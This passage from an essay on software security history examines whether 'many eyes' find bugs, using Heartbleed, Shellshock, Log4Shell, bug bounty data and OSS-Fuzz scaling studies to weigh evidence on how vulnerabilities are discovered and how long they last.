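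OpenSSL's developers may not have been using an automated code analyser when the heartbeat code was added. Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, searched their commit messages for mentions of Coverity, an analyser that had first scanned OpenSSL in 2006. The mentions stopped in January 2009 and resumed in May 2014, a month after Heartbleed became public. Somebody may have run Coverity during those five years, but there is no sign that the developers acted on its results.

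Fuzzers had different difficulties. If a tester changes bytes at random, the server rejects most of the resulting messages before they reach any interesting code. In *Fix all the bugs*, Hanno Böck, a journalist who has found many bugs with fuzzers, called this approach easy but not very effective. Testers get further with templates for valid messages, but writing them takes a lot of work for every new protocol. Codenomicon did that work for TLS, and its fuzzer found Heartbleed. Even a fuzzer that reaches the faulty code may report nothing, because the bug rarely crashes the program.

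A year after the announcement, Böck (2015), in *How Heartbleed could've been found*, tested whether a general-purpose fuzzer could also have found the bug. He combined two free tools, the fuzzer american fuzzy lop (afl) and Address Sanitizer. afl records which paths through the program each input takes. When an input reaches a new path, afl keeps it and changes it further, which lets afl reach further into a program without templates. Address Sanitizer adds checks that stop the program with an error whenever it reads or writes outside the memory it has set aside. These checks made the program only about 1.8 times slower by the developers' own figures, whereas the older tool Valgrind made programs about 20 times slower.

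At that time, afl could feed a program only files, not network messages. Böck wrote a small program that connected two copies of OpenSSL over TLS and saved each message as a file. He then had afl alter the first message repeatedly. After about six hours on one machine, Address Sanitizer caught the Heartbleed bug, stopping the program as the function that handles heartbeats tried to read 32,768 bytes.

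The experiment is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because Böck knew there was a flaw to find and chose a version of OpenSSL that contained it, though he tried not to use what he knew about it. He also acknowledged that afl was barely known in early 2014 and probably not yet good enough to find Heartbleed easily. An earlier version had failed when he tried to combine it with Address Sanitizer. Seth Arnold of Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, pointed out in *Hanno Boeck found Heartbleed using afl + ASan!* (2015) that Böck's method would not extend far beyond the opening messages of a handful of protocols. But Kostya Serebryany repeated the result even faster with a different fuzzer, so it did not depend on afl alone.

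The security researcher David Wheeler had only speculated in 2014 that these tools would catch the flaw, and he thought Böck's confirmation was really important (Wheeler, 2015). Michal Zalewski, who wrote afl, was the person most puzzled by it. Commercial software vendors had always told him that they had no time to work on open-source projects. Zalewski (2015) found this unconvincing, since they would have loved the credit for such a discovery, and he wondered whether afl had been too awkward to set up. All of these people had access to OpenSSL's code, but somebody has to do the tedious work of connecting a fuzzer to a program before it can find anything.

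### Whether Linus's law survived

Many people took Heartbleed as a refutation of the many-eyes claim. Datamation's *does heartbleed disprove open source is safer* called it a blow to the image of open source, whose supporters had believed that such bugs shouldn't happen in code that people could read and worked with daily. The programmer Jeff Atwood was more specific in Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow*. He distinguished people who use a program from people who develop it, and thought that most people only see the outside of the code. He added that understanding someone else's code takes more effort than writing your own, so programmers produce new code much faster than qualified people can review it.

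Raymond replied within about a week. According to DesdeLinux's *With many glances, all mistakes will be obvious*, he argued that critics were paying too much attention to the known flaw and too little to the probably worse undiscovered flaws in closed software. He had recently been looking at the closed software in home internet routers and was appalled. He said "many eyes" referred more to people with different assumptions than to a large number of people, so a few reviewers who think differently can do better than a large group with the same blind spot. He also noted how quickly open-source developers had supplied a fix.

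Raymond may well be right about routers, but open code could be safer than closed code and still keep its flaws for years. Flaws that nobody has seen also can't be evidence for his law. His point about speed supports the claim about diagnosis. His point about assumptions makes the claim about discovery more plausible but also harder to apply, because nobody has a good way to count the different assumptions of a program's readers, though people can at least estimate how many users it has.

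In an interview that April, Raymond also said that there hadn't been any eyeballs on the Heartbleed bug. This is consistent with the law as he worded it, since he only promised results "given enough eyeballs". But it is hard to reconcile with his confidence in 2000 that Apache's users would quickly expose any flaw in its code. Apache servers made up 64% of the vulnerable popular sites in the first scan by Durumeric and colleagues. The servers' encryption came from a separate library, which evidently very few of their owners were checking.

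The security analyst Dan Geer gave open source more limited credit. *Dan Geer on Heartbleed and Software Monocultures* (Schneier, 2014) quotes him as calling openness "no talisman against error", though he thought nobody would have known about Heartbleed if OpenSSL had been closed. One of Schneier's readers reasonably asked why not. Codenomicon's fuzzer worked by sending messages, which a tester can also send to a closed program.

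In February 2015, Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, asked why people were finding such damaging flaws in open code if Linus's law was true. He answered that "in these cases the eyeballs weren't really looking" (Kerner 2015, *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security*). Zemlin was running a programme that paid people to look at open code, so he had an interest in this explanation, but OpenSSL's shortage of developers supports it. Bellovin's *Open Source Quality Challenge Redux* had made much the same point two days after Heartbleed was announced.

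Zemlin's answer is compatible with the conditional claim about discovery, that a flaw is likely to come to light if enough capable people examine the code. But anyone could give the same answer after any failure, so testing the claim requires some measure of how many people were examining the code before the flaw was found. His answer also undermines the claim about assurance, because it means that critical software on millions of machines can lack readers without its users realising.

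Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, proposed a weaker law in *Bug finding is slow in spite of many eyeballs*: "eventually, bugs are found". He looked at all 30 vulnerabilities reported in curl over 16 years. On average, each had been in the code for 2,100 days and about 30 releases by the time it was fixed. He considered them all pretty obvious once pointed out. Most of the people who reported them had run into a problem and looked for its cause, rather than finding the bug by reading the code.

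Stenberg's figures separate diagnosis from discovery unusually clearly. The project published each flaw an average of about 19 days after hearing of it, so the typical flaw went undiscovered for about a hundred times as long as the project took to announce it. Like the OpenBSD figures, the 2,100 days exclude any flaws that nobody had yet found. Half of the reports had arrived in the previous two years, although the code had been growing fairly steadily, and Stenberg thought more people might have started looking.

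Stenberg's law is easier to believe than Raymond's but much less useful. Because "eventually" sets no deadline, the law is compatible with any record, even one in which a flaw lasts for decades, so it provides almost no assurance about code that is five or ten years old. It also fits Heartbleed only loosely, because Stenberg thought people usually find bugs by accident, while Codenomicon found this one with a tool built to search for flaws.

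### Paying people to look

Before Heartbleed, the foundation that supported OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations. Contract work also helped fund the developers, but it tended to add new features rather than maintain old code. Walden counted no full-time developers, while Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation, counted one. Synopsys quoted him as calling for "at least a half dozen". In *How the OpenSSL community was built on Heartbleed*, Jon Ericson, the foundation's community manager, wrote that the earlier team had fewer than ten regular contributors and "1 1/2 maintainers". Nearly 1,500 reported issues were unanswered.

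On 24 April 2014, the Linux Foundation announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative, through which technology companies would pay for work on open-source software that the internet depended on. Thirteen companies each pledged $100,000 a year for three years. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit, and other donations paid for two more developers. In July, the OpenSSL team began requiring a core member to approve every change. By December, the team had grown from two main developers to fifteen members.

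Google and the OpenBSD project each made their own version of the library instead. OpenSSL's team spent most of a year recruiting and planning, then began a large clean-up in February 2015. The team reformatted the code in a consistent style and deleted support for obsolete machines and insecure old protocols. The code shrank by about 11%. They also introduced fuzzing and wrote many more automated tests.

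Walden fitted separate trend lines to OpenSSL's monthly activity before and after April 2014, and estimated that changes jumped from about 46 a month to about 169. Only 51 people had contributed code in the fifteen years before Heartbleed, compared with 554 afterwards. Of those 554, 331 made only one change, so most of the newcomers were not regular readers of the code.

| Period | Vulnerabilities reported | Per year | Average severity (out of 10) |
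|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2014 | 64 | 4.0 | 5.63 |
| 2014 to 2016 | 91 | 30.3 | 5.25 |
| 2017 to 2019 | 22 | 7.3 | 4.18 |

Of the 91 OpenSSL vulnerabilities reported between 2014 and 2016, only five were in code written after Heartbleed. The other 86 were in older code, where 150 vulnerabilities were known by the end of 2016. People had found only 64 of those 150, or 43%, before 2014, so OpenSSL's short list of known flaws had been a misleading sign of its security. Walden concluded that a low count may just mean that a project is making little effort to search for vulnerabilities.

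The increase is some of the best evidence for the claim about discovery, since OpenSSL was already extremely popular and the main change was that more people were working on it. But Walden studied only OpenSSL, without comparing it to a similar project that didn't get the money and publicity. Fuzzers were also improving at the time, and fuzzing found the flaw in all sixteen OpenSSL vulnerability reports that specify a technique. The new team may also have been more willing to list minor flaws as vulnerabilities, although the average severity fell only slightly in the first three years.

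The fall after 2016 is harder to interpret. Reports returned to about seven a year, the same average as in the four years before Heartbleed. But hardly anyone was searching for flaws in those years, whereas after 2016 the project had active developers and regular fuzzing, and outside auditors found two flaws in a new release before it came out. The same count was therefore a better sign after 2016 than before 2014, and the remaining flaws were less severe on average. Some were still undiscovered, however, and OpenSSL fixed another twelve in January 2026.

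## Shellshock and Log4Shell, 1989 to 2021: features that became vulnerabilities

Heartbleed was an ordinary mistake in which the programmer left out a check he would have wanted. Shellshock, a flaw in Bash, a program on many Linux and Apple computers, became public in September 2014, five months after Heartbleed. It had been in the code for 25 years. Log4Shell, a flaw in the logging library Log4j, became public in December 2021 after eight years. Both flaws came from convenient features that worked as intended. The features were dangerous only in combination with other software, some of which did not exist when programmers wrote them. A reviewer looking for mistakes can easily approve such a feature.

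### How Bash passed on its functions

Bash is a shell, a program that runs the commands people type or save in files called scripts. A user can group several commands under one name as a function, such as a "backup" function that might copy a folder and then send an email. Brian Fox, Bash's first developer, wanted a copy of Bash to be able to use functions from the copy that started it.

Programs can pass environment variables to the programs they start. Each variable has a name and some text, such as the user's preferred language. Fox had Bash write a function's definition as text and store it in a variable with the function's name. When a new copy of Bash started, it checked all its variables for text beginning with the punctuation that opens a function definition. Stéphane Chazelas, who discovered Shellshock, called the code very simple in *Re: Shellshock timeline* (2014). The code replaced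 the equals sign between the name and the text with a space, then interpreted the result as Bash code.

Bash gave the whole text to the interpreter that runs ordinary commands, with no separate procedure for reading one definition and stopping. The interpreter stored the function and then ran whatever followed it. This was harmless when Bash had written the text itself, because nothing followed the function. But anyone else who could put text into a variable could add a command after the function, and Bash would run that command on startup, even if nobody ever used the function.

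Fox added the feature on 5 August 1989 and released it about four weeks later in version 1.03. Bash's change log records the 1989 date, and Bash's maintainer, Chet Ramey, confirmed it in *Re: when was shellshock introduced* (2014), although many early reports, including *Bash gets shellshocked* (Edge, 2014), dated the flaw to 1992. On 8 September 1989, Fox publicly explained how the feature worked in a post on Usenet, an early discussion network. Eric Kobrin of the internet company Akamai found the post 25 years later and told the oss-sec mailing list (2014) that Fox had been advertising "a vulnerability in disguise".

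### Strangers' text in environment variables

It is debatable whether the code was a vulnerability in 1989. The web did not exist, and environment variables normally came from the person running the program. Bash's feature gave little extra power to someone who could set any variable, because that person could already take over a script in other ways, such as by changing the variable that tells the shell where to look for programs.

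Web servers changed this when they began to use the Common Gateway Interface (CGI), a convention for having a separate program produce a page. The server starts the program and puts details of the visitor's request, such as the browser's name, into environment variables. The visitor can choose much of the text in these variables, though the server chooses their names. If the program was a Bash script, Bash ran any command the visitor had added to that text, and the visitor did not need a password.

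A site could be vulnerable even if its programmers had never written a Bash script, because many programming languages start other programs through the system's default shell, which was Bash on Red Hat's version of Linux. Edge listed several other routes of attack, including some mail servers and the software that configures a computer when it joins a network. Shellshock also affected SSH, a system for logging in to other computers. An administrator can restrict an SSH account to a single command, but Shellshock let the account's user run others.

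Debian and Ubuntu were less exposed because they had switched their scripts to a smaller shell, dash, mainly to make them start faster. In *Shellshock* (2014), David Wheeler counted about 116,000 lines of code in Bash and 14,000 in dash. The switch had protected more machines from Shellshock than 25 years of public access to Bash's code.

An expert could reasonably have approved Fox's code in 1989, but the approval would have been out of date within a few years, even if nobody had changed a line. This is a problem for the claim about assurance, because as Bash gained years of use, people were also connecting it to new sources of text that no earlier reviewer had considered.

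### How Chazelas found it

Wheeler asked Chazelas on a public mailing list how he had found Shellshock. In his reply, *How DID you find Shellshock?* (2014), Chazelas said that he had neither seen an attack nor looked at Bash's code. In July 2014, he had reported a flaw in how the GNU C library, a basic component of Linux, handled environment variables. Attackers could exploit that flaw through SSH, and some of Bash's behaviors made it worse.

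Chazelas described his next steps in *How was the Shellshock Bash vulnerability found* (2014). SSH servers commonly accept language settings from the people who log in, as variables whose names begin with "LC_". He vaguely remembered that Bash also used variables to pass on functions. He almost dropped the idea, because at worst an attacker seemed able to define a command with a name like "LC_something", which no script would ever use. Then he wondered how Bash read the functions back in. If its developers had done it in the simplest way, Bash might run other text along with the function. On 12 September, a few quick tests confirmed that Bash ran the extra text, and that an attacker could use a variable with any name.

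Other people had come close to finding Shellshock ten years earlier. The program Sudo lets users run selected commands with an administrator's powers. Its developers' alert, *Bash scripts run via Sudo can be subverted*, explained that Bash searches its variables for text beginning with a pair of parentheses and turns each match into a function. A user could therefore give a function the same name as a program that a script relied on, and the script would run the function instead. The CVE entry for this flaw dates from November 2004, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2004). Red Hat stated in *CVE-2004-1051* that it did not consider the flaw a security issue.

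The alert gave readers most of what they needed to find Shellshock. But the attack it described worked only if the attacker could choose a variable's name, and web servers choose the names themselves. Chazelas had nearly given up for much the same reason. Because the alert already explained why the feature was dangerous, readers may have seen no reason to ask what Bash did with any text after the function.

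Wheeler quoted a reader of Schneier's blog who thought somebody would have noticed the problem earlier if Bash's manual had explained exactly how the feature worked. This is plausible, since few people knew about the feature. Wheeler had used Bash daily since about 1995 without hearing of it, and Zalewski, who wrote the fuzzer afl, had not known about it either. But Fox's post and the sudo alert had both explained the mechanism in public, so a better manual might not have been enough.

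### The first fix fails

Chazelas reported the flaw to Ramey and to several Linux distributors. They prepared a fix in private and disclosed the flaw and the fix together on 24 September, twelve days after his report. The fix made Bash stop at the end of the function definition, but Bash still sent text from any variable to its parser, the part that works out what a command means. Nobody had designed the parser to handle text from an attacker.

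Two and a half hours after the announcement, Florian Weimer of Red Hat warned that a bug in the parser could reopen the vulnerability. Someone had privately pointed out to him that the patched version still imported functions. About seven hours after the announcement, Tavis Ormandy of Google published such a bug.

Weimer published a more general fix less than 23 hours after the announcement. With his change, Bash imports functions only from variables whose names have a special prefix and suffix, and visitors to a website can't choose those names. Zalewski had suggested a prefix, and another programmer, Eric Blake, had suggested a suffix. Ramey first released a patch for Ormandy's bug alone, then adopted Weimer's approach on 27 September.

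This is good evidence for the claim about diagnosis. The private group had worked on the problem for twelve days, and the public found a better solution in less than one. Weimer had already helped prepare the original announcement, but the objection and two parts of his solution came from the public discussion. The episode also shows that an "obvious" fix can be wrong, since the people who knew most about the flaw had misunderstood its extent. Attackers were just as quick and soon used Shellshock to build a network of hijacked machines.

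By early October, people had found four more errors in the parser. Red Hat's *Frequently asked questions about Shellshock Bash flaws* credits Weimer with finding more problems after the one Ormandy found, and Zalewski found the last two with afl. Shellshock therefore has six CVE entries, although Weimer's fix kept attackers from reaching any of the parser errors.

Fox was still proud of Bash, and Wheeler quotes him as saying that 27 years before the first such bug was "a pretty impressive ratio of usage to bugs found". This is the simplest form of the claim about assurance. The ratio was so high partly because few people had searched Bash for vulnerabilities. Once people did, they found five more within about a week. Parser errors hardly mattered while everyone believed that only trusted text reached the parser, so it would be unfair to say that earlier readers had missed all five. Zalewski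 thought that, before Shellshock, auditing Bash would have seemed no more worthwhile than auditing uname, a tiny program that prints the name of the operating system.

Raymond's supporters could object that Bash was not a good test of his law because, according to Edge, it had a single maintainer and a development process somewhat like Raymond's cathedral. The objection is weaker for Log4j, where an outsider proposed the feature and the project's team reviewed it in the open.

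### How a log entry could run code

Large programs log events such as sign-ins and errors so that staff can work out what happened when something goes wrong. Most programmers use a logging library rather than write this code themselves. Log4j is a popular one for the programming language Java, and volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation. When somebody mistypes a password, for example, the program might pass Log4j the message "failed sign-in by maria", and Log4j adds the time and saves the message.

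Log4j could also replace special expressions with other text, a feature called lookup. An administrator running a program on fifty machines could use one expression for the machine's name, and each machine would fill in its own. But Log4j searched the whole message for these expressions, including any text a user had typed.

In July 2013, a member of the open-source community requested a new kind of lookup for Log4j and supplied the code. The lookup used the Java Naming and Directory Interface (JNDI), through which Java programs can request information by name from other computers. The Log4j team reviewed the code and accepted it on 18 July, a day after the request. These details come from *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the first report by the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up to investigate major security incidents.

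A computer that answers a JNDI request can direct the program to Java code, which the program then downloads and runs. Log4j did not properly restrict which computers it would contact. An attacker could therefore go to a website's sign-in form and enter, as the username, an expression containing the address of a computer they controlled. The sign-in would fail, the website would log the username, and Log4j would find the expression and contact the attacker's computer. The website's server would then run the attacker's code. Any other input that the website logged, such as a search query, could work just as well.

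Changed surroundings explain Log4Shell less well than Shellshock. Websites already logged text from strangers in 2013, so the lookup was dangerous from its first release. But the consequences grew as more programs included Log4j. The Board reported 28.6 million downloads in the three months before November 2021, and by mid-December almost 7,000 other open-source projects depended on the library.

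In August 2016, Alvaro Muñoz and Oleksandr Mirosh showed at Black Hat, a large security conference, how attackers could use JNDI lookups to run code of their choice. The Board also listed related research from 2015, 2017 and 2019. A security engineer at Alibaba's cloud business reported the flaw to Apache on 24 November 2021, more than five years after the Black Hat talk.

This delay is strong evidence against a general version of the claim about discovery. Log4j's code was public and very widely used, and the method of attack was also public, yet apparently nobody connected them. Somebody may have done so secretly, but the Board examined both classified and public information and found no sign of attacks before December 2021. Attackers and defenders may have overlooked the flaw equally, as Anderson's symmetry argument would suggest.

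### More flaws within three weeks

Apache thought Log4j had too many users for the flaw to stay secret while everyone prepared, and its developers began reviewing a fix in public on 29 November. On 9 December, before Apache had released the fix, a Chinese security company posted about the flaw on the messaging service WeChat. The Board thought the company might have learned of it from a preliminary version of the fix, but could not confirm this. Apache released the official fix early, on 10 December. Five days after the flaw became public, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts per second to exploit it. Anderson had warned that open code can help attackers while users wait for a fix, and in this case the public review of the fix may have revealed the flaw.

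As with Bash, the first disclosure led to others.

| Program | Made public | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Bash | 24 September 2014 | Run commands placed after a function definition |
| Bash | 24 September 2014 | Run commands despite the first fix |
| Bash | Late September 2014 | Exploit two further errors in the parser |
| Bash | 1 October 2014 | Exploit two more parser errors, found by fuzzing |
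| Log4j | 9 December 2021 | Run code by getting an expression into a log |
| Log4j | 14 December 2021 | Run code despite the first fix |
| Log4j | 14 December 2021 | Run code through the older Log4j 1.2 |
| Log4j | 18 December 2021 | Stop a program from working |
| Log4j | 28 December 2021 | Run code after changing Log4j's settings file |

Some of the later Log4j flaws were less serious than the first. An attacker who can change a program's settings file, for instance, already has considerable access to the system. But Log4j 1.2 was an earlier generation of the library, so people were evidently finding problems in old code as well as in the hurried fixes.

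Careful reviewers could have missed some of these flaws. After each first disclosure, people knew where to look and what kind of attack to try, which made related flaws much easier to find. The clusters therefore show that few people, if any, had examined the code with that kind of attack in mind, but not that nobody had read it. The evidence of neglect is stronger for Bash, because an ordinary fuzzer found serious errors in the parser almost as soon as somebody tried it.

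### The Board's findings

The Board concluded that a focused review in 2013 could have found the flaw if the reviewer had enough experience with the security risks of JNDI. The volunteers who ran Log4j did not have the resources for such a review. They told the Board that automated security tests would not have caught the flaw, although an extensive audit might have. The Board added that the volunteers might not have introduced the flaw if they had been trained in secure programming.

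These findings are reasonable, but the Board had hindsight. The earliest warning on its list dates from 2015, so few people in 2013 could have had the experience the Board described. Money would have helped only if the project had known to hire one of those people. The failure is harder to excuse after the 2016 Black Hat talk, because any reviewer could then have looked up the attack.

In July 2022, the Board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and predicted that vulnerable copies would remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. Log4j is often embedded in a component of another product, so many organisations do not know they have it, and Apache has no list of Log4j users. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on its response. The Board was surprised that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted, but it noted that nobody had reliable figures on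 exploitation.

Vulnerability lifetime doesn't include the time people remain exposed after a fix. Log4Shell's lifetime was about 8.4 years, from when the Log4j project accepted the lookup to the first fix in its code. If the Board is right, some people will remain exposed for longer after the fix than before it.

### What a reviewer would have needed to know

A reviewer could have understood every line of Bash's code without seeing the danger, which came from the way web servers used environment variables. Reading a web server's code would probably not have exposed it either, because that code followed the CGI convention correctly. To object to Fox's feature, a reviewer had to know that Bash ran any text after a function definition, that other programs put strangers' text into variables, and that those programs might then start Bash. In 1989, the reviewer would also have had to predict that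 people would build such programs.

A reviewer of the Log4j lookup did not have to predict anything, but had to combine two facts from different places. One was that Log4j searched users' text for expressions, and the other was that a JNDI request could bring back code and run it. Suppose that one reader in a hundred knows the first fact, one in a hundred knows the second, and the two are independent. A thousand readers will include about ten who know each, but only one reader in 10,000 knows both. The chance that anyone in the crowd knows both is

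1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 10%.

Raising this to 50% would take about 6,900 readers. These numbers are invented, and in practice Java experts are more likely than other people to know both facts. But the example shows that a crowd can have all the necessary knowledge and still miss a flaw, because without a symptom to discuss, the ten people who understand JNDI have no reason to talk to the ten who understand Log4j's expressions.

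Extra readers help even less if they share the same mistaken assumption. Ten thousand people who assume that a shell's variables come from a trusted user are hardly more likely than one to object to Fox's feature. For example, everyone who read the sudo alert learned how Bash imported functions, but apparently nobody questioned whether web servers were safe.

General rules can help reviewers catch some dangerous features before anyone knows how to attack them. Wheeler recommended keeping data separate from code, so that a program never runs text it received as data. He also thought that Bash should import functions only when a user asks for them. A reviewer with these rules could have objected to both features without foreseeing the web or knowing about attacks on JNDI. Some programmers had already made similar choices. The developers of ksh, another shell, deliberately chose not to let it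 import functions, although in 1989 Ramey considered the feature an advantage of Bash. Early versions of the web language PHP automatically copied values from visitors into a program's own variables, and its developers turned this off by default long before Shellshock.

Such rules are hard to enforce. A shell exists to run text as commands, so a strict reviewer would object to a lot of harmless code. In 1989, Fox would have had to give up a useful feature to prevent an attack that nobody could yet describe. Automated tools have a similar difficulty. AddressSanitizer can rely on a simple rule about memory, but no equally simple rule determines when a shell should run a command. Wheeler quotes the security researcher Crispin Cowan as saying that flaws of this kind are much harder to detect than memory errors.

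Raymond replied to critics after Heartbleed that many eyes should mean people with different assumptions. That argument applies better to Shellshock than to Heartbleed. Chazelas found the Shellshock flaw because he had spent part of the summer of 2014 thinking about how SSH passes on language settings, which few other Bash users had reason to do. A project can try to attract readers with varied backgrounds, but before September 2014 nobody could have told Ramey that he needed someone who was worried about language settings.

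## Paid bug hunters and fuzzers, 2014 to 2023: what additional effort buys

A project that doesn't know which expertise it lacks can offer money to anyone who finds a flaw. Many organisations made such offers after 2014, and Google began to test open-source programs automatically on thousands of its own machines. Both methods found many vulnerabilities and left records that researchers could use to estimate how many more flaws turn up when more people or machines search.

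### Two percent of contributors' time

Most open-source contributors do very little of this searching unprompted. The Linux Foundation (2020) surveyed contributors with Harvard's Laboratory for Innovation Science. On average, respondents spent 2.27% of their contribution time on security, or less than 14 minutes in ten hours, and they had little desire to spend more. One respondent called security a "soul-withering chore", according to Dark Reading's *Open Source Developers Still Not Interested in Secure Coding*.

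The exact percentage is not very reliable. AIwire's *Open Source Survey Reviews Project Security and Sustainability Issues* (2020) reported that just over 600 of the 1,866 respondents completed the survey. Few people can estimate their own working time that precisely, either. But even if the true average were three times as high, it would be only about 40 minutes in a ten-hour week.

Lack of pay is not the whole explanation, because employers were already paying nearly half of the respondents to contribute. Contributors' main motives were to add a feature or fix they needed, to learn and to do creative work. This fits Viega's observation that programmers read the part of the code they want to change. The survey report, co-written by David Wheeler, recommended finding other incentives for security work rather than leaving it all to contributors.

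### What one more hunter finds

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for the flaws they report. The organisation announces what people may attack and roughly what it will pay. A hunter reports a flaw privately, and the organisation checks the report, pays the hunter and fixes the flaw. Usually only the first person to report a flaw is paid. The computer scientist Donald Knuth started the first known bounty in 1985, for errors in his book *TeX: The Program*. The Pentagon launched one in 2016, and AI companies now offer them for flaws in their models.

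*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) covers 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that has run bounties for many organisations since December 2013. The researchers chose programmes that disclosed their rewards, and recorded who earned each one and when. Some programmes belonged to companies such as Twitter, whose code outsiders mostly can't read, so the study is about searching for flaws in general rather than reading open code.

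Hunters who had found one flaw in a programme were much less likely to find many more. The chance of a hunter making a k-th find fell roughly as k^(−1.85) within a single programme, and more slowly, as k^(−1.05), across all programmes.

| Hunter's find | Likelihood in one programme, compared with the first find | Likelihood across all programmes, compared with the first find |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 28% | 48% |
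| 5th | 5% | 18% |
| 10th | 1.4% | 9% |

Rewards did not rise fast enough to make up for the falling chance of finding another bug in the same programme. By the tenth find, a hunter's total earnings were about 25 times the first reward, but a hunter was only about one seventieth as likely to make a tenth find as a first. Hunters therefore had good reason to try a different programme.

The organisation did better, because it could recruit more hunters. The number of flaws found in a programme grew as the number of hunters to the power 1.10, so a programme with ten times as many hunters found about 12.6 times as many flaws. Maillart and colleagues explained both results with a theory that Ross Anderson had helped develop in 1999. Each hunter has particular skills and habits of thought, and tests the software slightly differently. Once hunters have found the flaws that suit their methods, they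 struggle to find more, because people can't easily change how they think. A newcomer may find some of the remaining flaws quickly.

They therefore advised organisations to spend money on recruiting new hunters rather than keeping those who had done well. They criticised Uber for using its bounty programme to select people to hire, since hunters who did not expect a job might lose interest. Raymond had made much the same argument for variety after Heartbleed.

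The evidence for recruiting more people is weaker than the exponent suggests. The data recorded only rewards, so a hunter who searched for weeks and found nothing would probably not appear in it. If only hunters who found at least one flaw are counted, a programme with ten times as many hunters will almost automatically have about ten times as many finds. Large, well-paid programmes may also attract more hunters because they have more flaws to find. The researchers had no record of hours worked, so they couldn't tell whether hunters stopped because they ran out of ideas or because they expected to earn more elsewhere.

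There is some evidence for the second explanation. After a programme's launch, weekly finds fell roughly as 1/t^0.4, so the tenth week brought about 40% as many as the first. But existing programmes also received fewer reports in months when new ones opened, about 1.2 fewer each per launch in the simplest statistical model. At least part of the fall therefore seems to have come from hunters moving on, which Ozment and Schechter could not rule out for OpenBSD.

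### Ten trillion inputs a day

In December 2016, Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. Someone first has to write a fuzz target, a short program that passes generated data to one part of the project, such as the code that reads an image file. Google's machines then keep running the target as the project's code changes, using fuzzers that work much like the combination of afl and Address Sanitizer in Böck's experiment. The service reports crashes to the maintainers.

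By May 2017, the OSS-Fuzz service was processing 10 trillion inputs a day and often caught new flaws within hours of their entering the code, according to *OSS-Fuzz* (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017). Google offered people $1,000 to $20,000 to connect a project to the service, and had paid out $600,000 by the time SecurityWeek published *Google Shells Out $600,000 for OSS-Fuzz Project Integrations*.

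Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page has published running totals for the service.

| Date | Projects | Bugs | Vulnerabilities | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | 47 | Over 1,000 | 264 (potential) | Chang and colleagues |
| January 2021 | 375 | Over 25,000 | Not given | Google |
| August 2023 | 1,000 | 36,000 | Over 10,000 | Google |
| May 2025 | 1,000 | 50,000 | Over 13,000 | Google |

These large totals support a version of the claim about discovery in which machines do most of the searching. But Google kept adding projects and programmers kept introducing new flaws, so the totals don't show whether old flaws were running out. They also don't show whether fuzzing shortened vulnerability lifetimes, which would require knowing when each flaw entered the code.

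### Twice the machines, a few more flaws

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, asked how many more flaws a fuzzer finds when it has more machines. They ran LibFuzzer, one of the fuzzers that OSS-Fuzz uses, for six hours on each of 263 OSS-Fuzz programs and on each of 25 test programs containing a known vulnerability. They also ran afl on six more programs for at least four days each. The experiments took more than four years of processor time.

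The researchers used a long run on one machine to stand in for a short run on hundreds. They assumed that two machines do in one hour what one machine does in two, with no time lost to coordination.

Their first result was that more machines find the same flaws proportionally sooner. One machine took 5 hours and 55 minutes to crash 166 of the OSS-Fuzz runs, and 512 machines would do it in under a minute. This follows almost directly from the assumption, since 355 minutes divided by 512 is about 42 seconds.

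The second result is more informative because it depends on how quickly the rate of new discoveries fell during the runs. Each doubling of the number of machines led the fuzzer to find only about as many additional flaws as the previous doubling had. Code coverage, the share of a program's code that the inputs reach, grew in a similar way or more slowly. For the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

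Suppose that one machine finds ten flaws in a program in a 30-day month, and that every doubling adds two more.

| Machines | Flaws found in a month | Time to find the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 days |
| 2 | 12 | 15 days |
| 4 | 14 | 7.5 days |
| 32 | 20 | 22.5 hours |
| 1,024 | 30 | 42 minutes |

Doubling the number of flaws found takes 32 machines, and tripling it takes 1,024. The number of machines needed to find flaws at a steady rate also grows quickly. A project that starts with one machine and wants two more flaws every month needs one machine in the second month, two in the third and 1,024 in the twelfth.

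The reason is that some flaws are far easier to trigger than others. The formula for a crowd of readers also applies to a simple fuzzer, if n is the number of random inputs and p is the chance that a single input triggers the flaw. Suppose p is one in a thousand for the easiest flaw, one in two thousand for the next, one in four thousand for the one after that, and so on. Doubling the number of inputs then triggers roughly one more flaw. Most of the extra inputs that trigger any flaw trigger an easier one again.

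Anderson's model also predicts that each doubling of the number of tests finds about the same number of flaws. If testers find flaws at a rate of K/t after t tests, the next t tests find about K × ln 2, or 0.69K, whether t is a thousand or a billion. Böhme and Falk noted that this pattern would not hold if every flaw were equally hard to find.

Extra hunters therefore seem to contribute differently from extra machines, because a new hunter may try something nobody else has tried, while a new machine runs the same fuzzer as the rest. The comparison is rough because the bounty data has weaknesses, but it suggests that a crowd's size matters less if its members all search the same way.

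### Flaws that need a different search

A better method can make a flaw easier to find. A new fuzzer that raises p from one in a billion to one in a million helps find that flaw as much as running a thousand times as many machines would. Böhme and Falk quote the fuzzing researcher Cornelius Aschermann, who pointed out that the difficulty of finding a bug is not fixed. For example, a fuzzer that knows the grammar of valid inputs can reach more code with a fraction of the computing power.

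For some flaws, p is effectively zero until somebody changes how they search. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes GStreamer, which opens video and audio files on many Linux desktops. OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing it for seven years when a researcher at GitHub found 29 new vulnerabilities in December 2024. GStreamer had two active fuzz targets, compared with 139 for OpenSSL, and they reached about 19% of its code. Running them on more machines would have done little to find bugs in the other 81%, which needed new targets.

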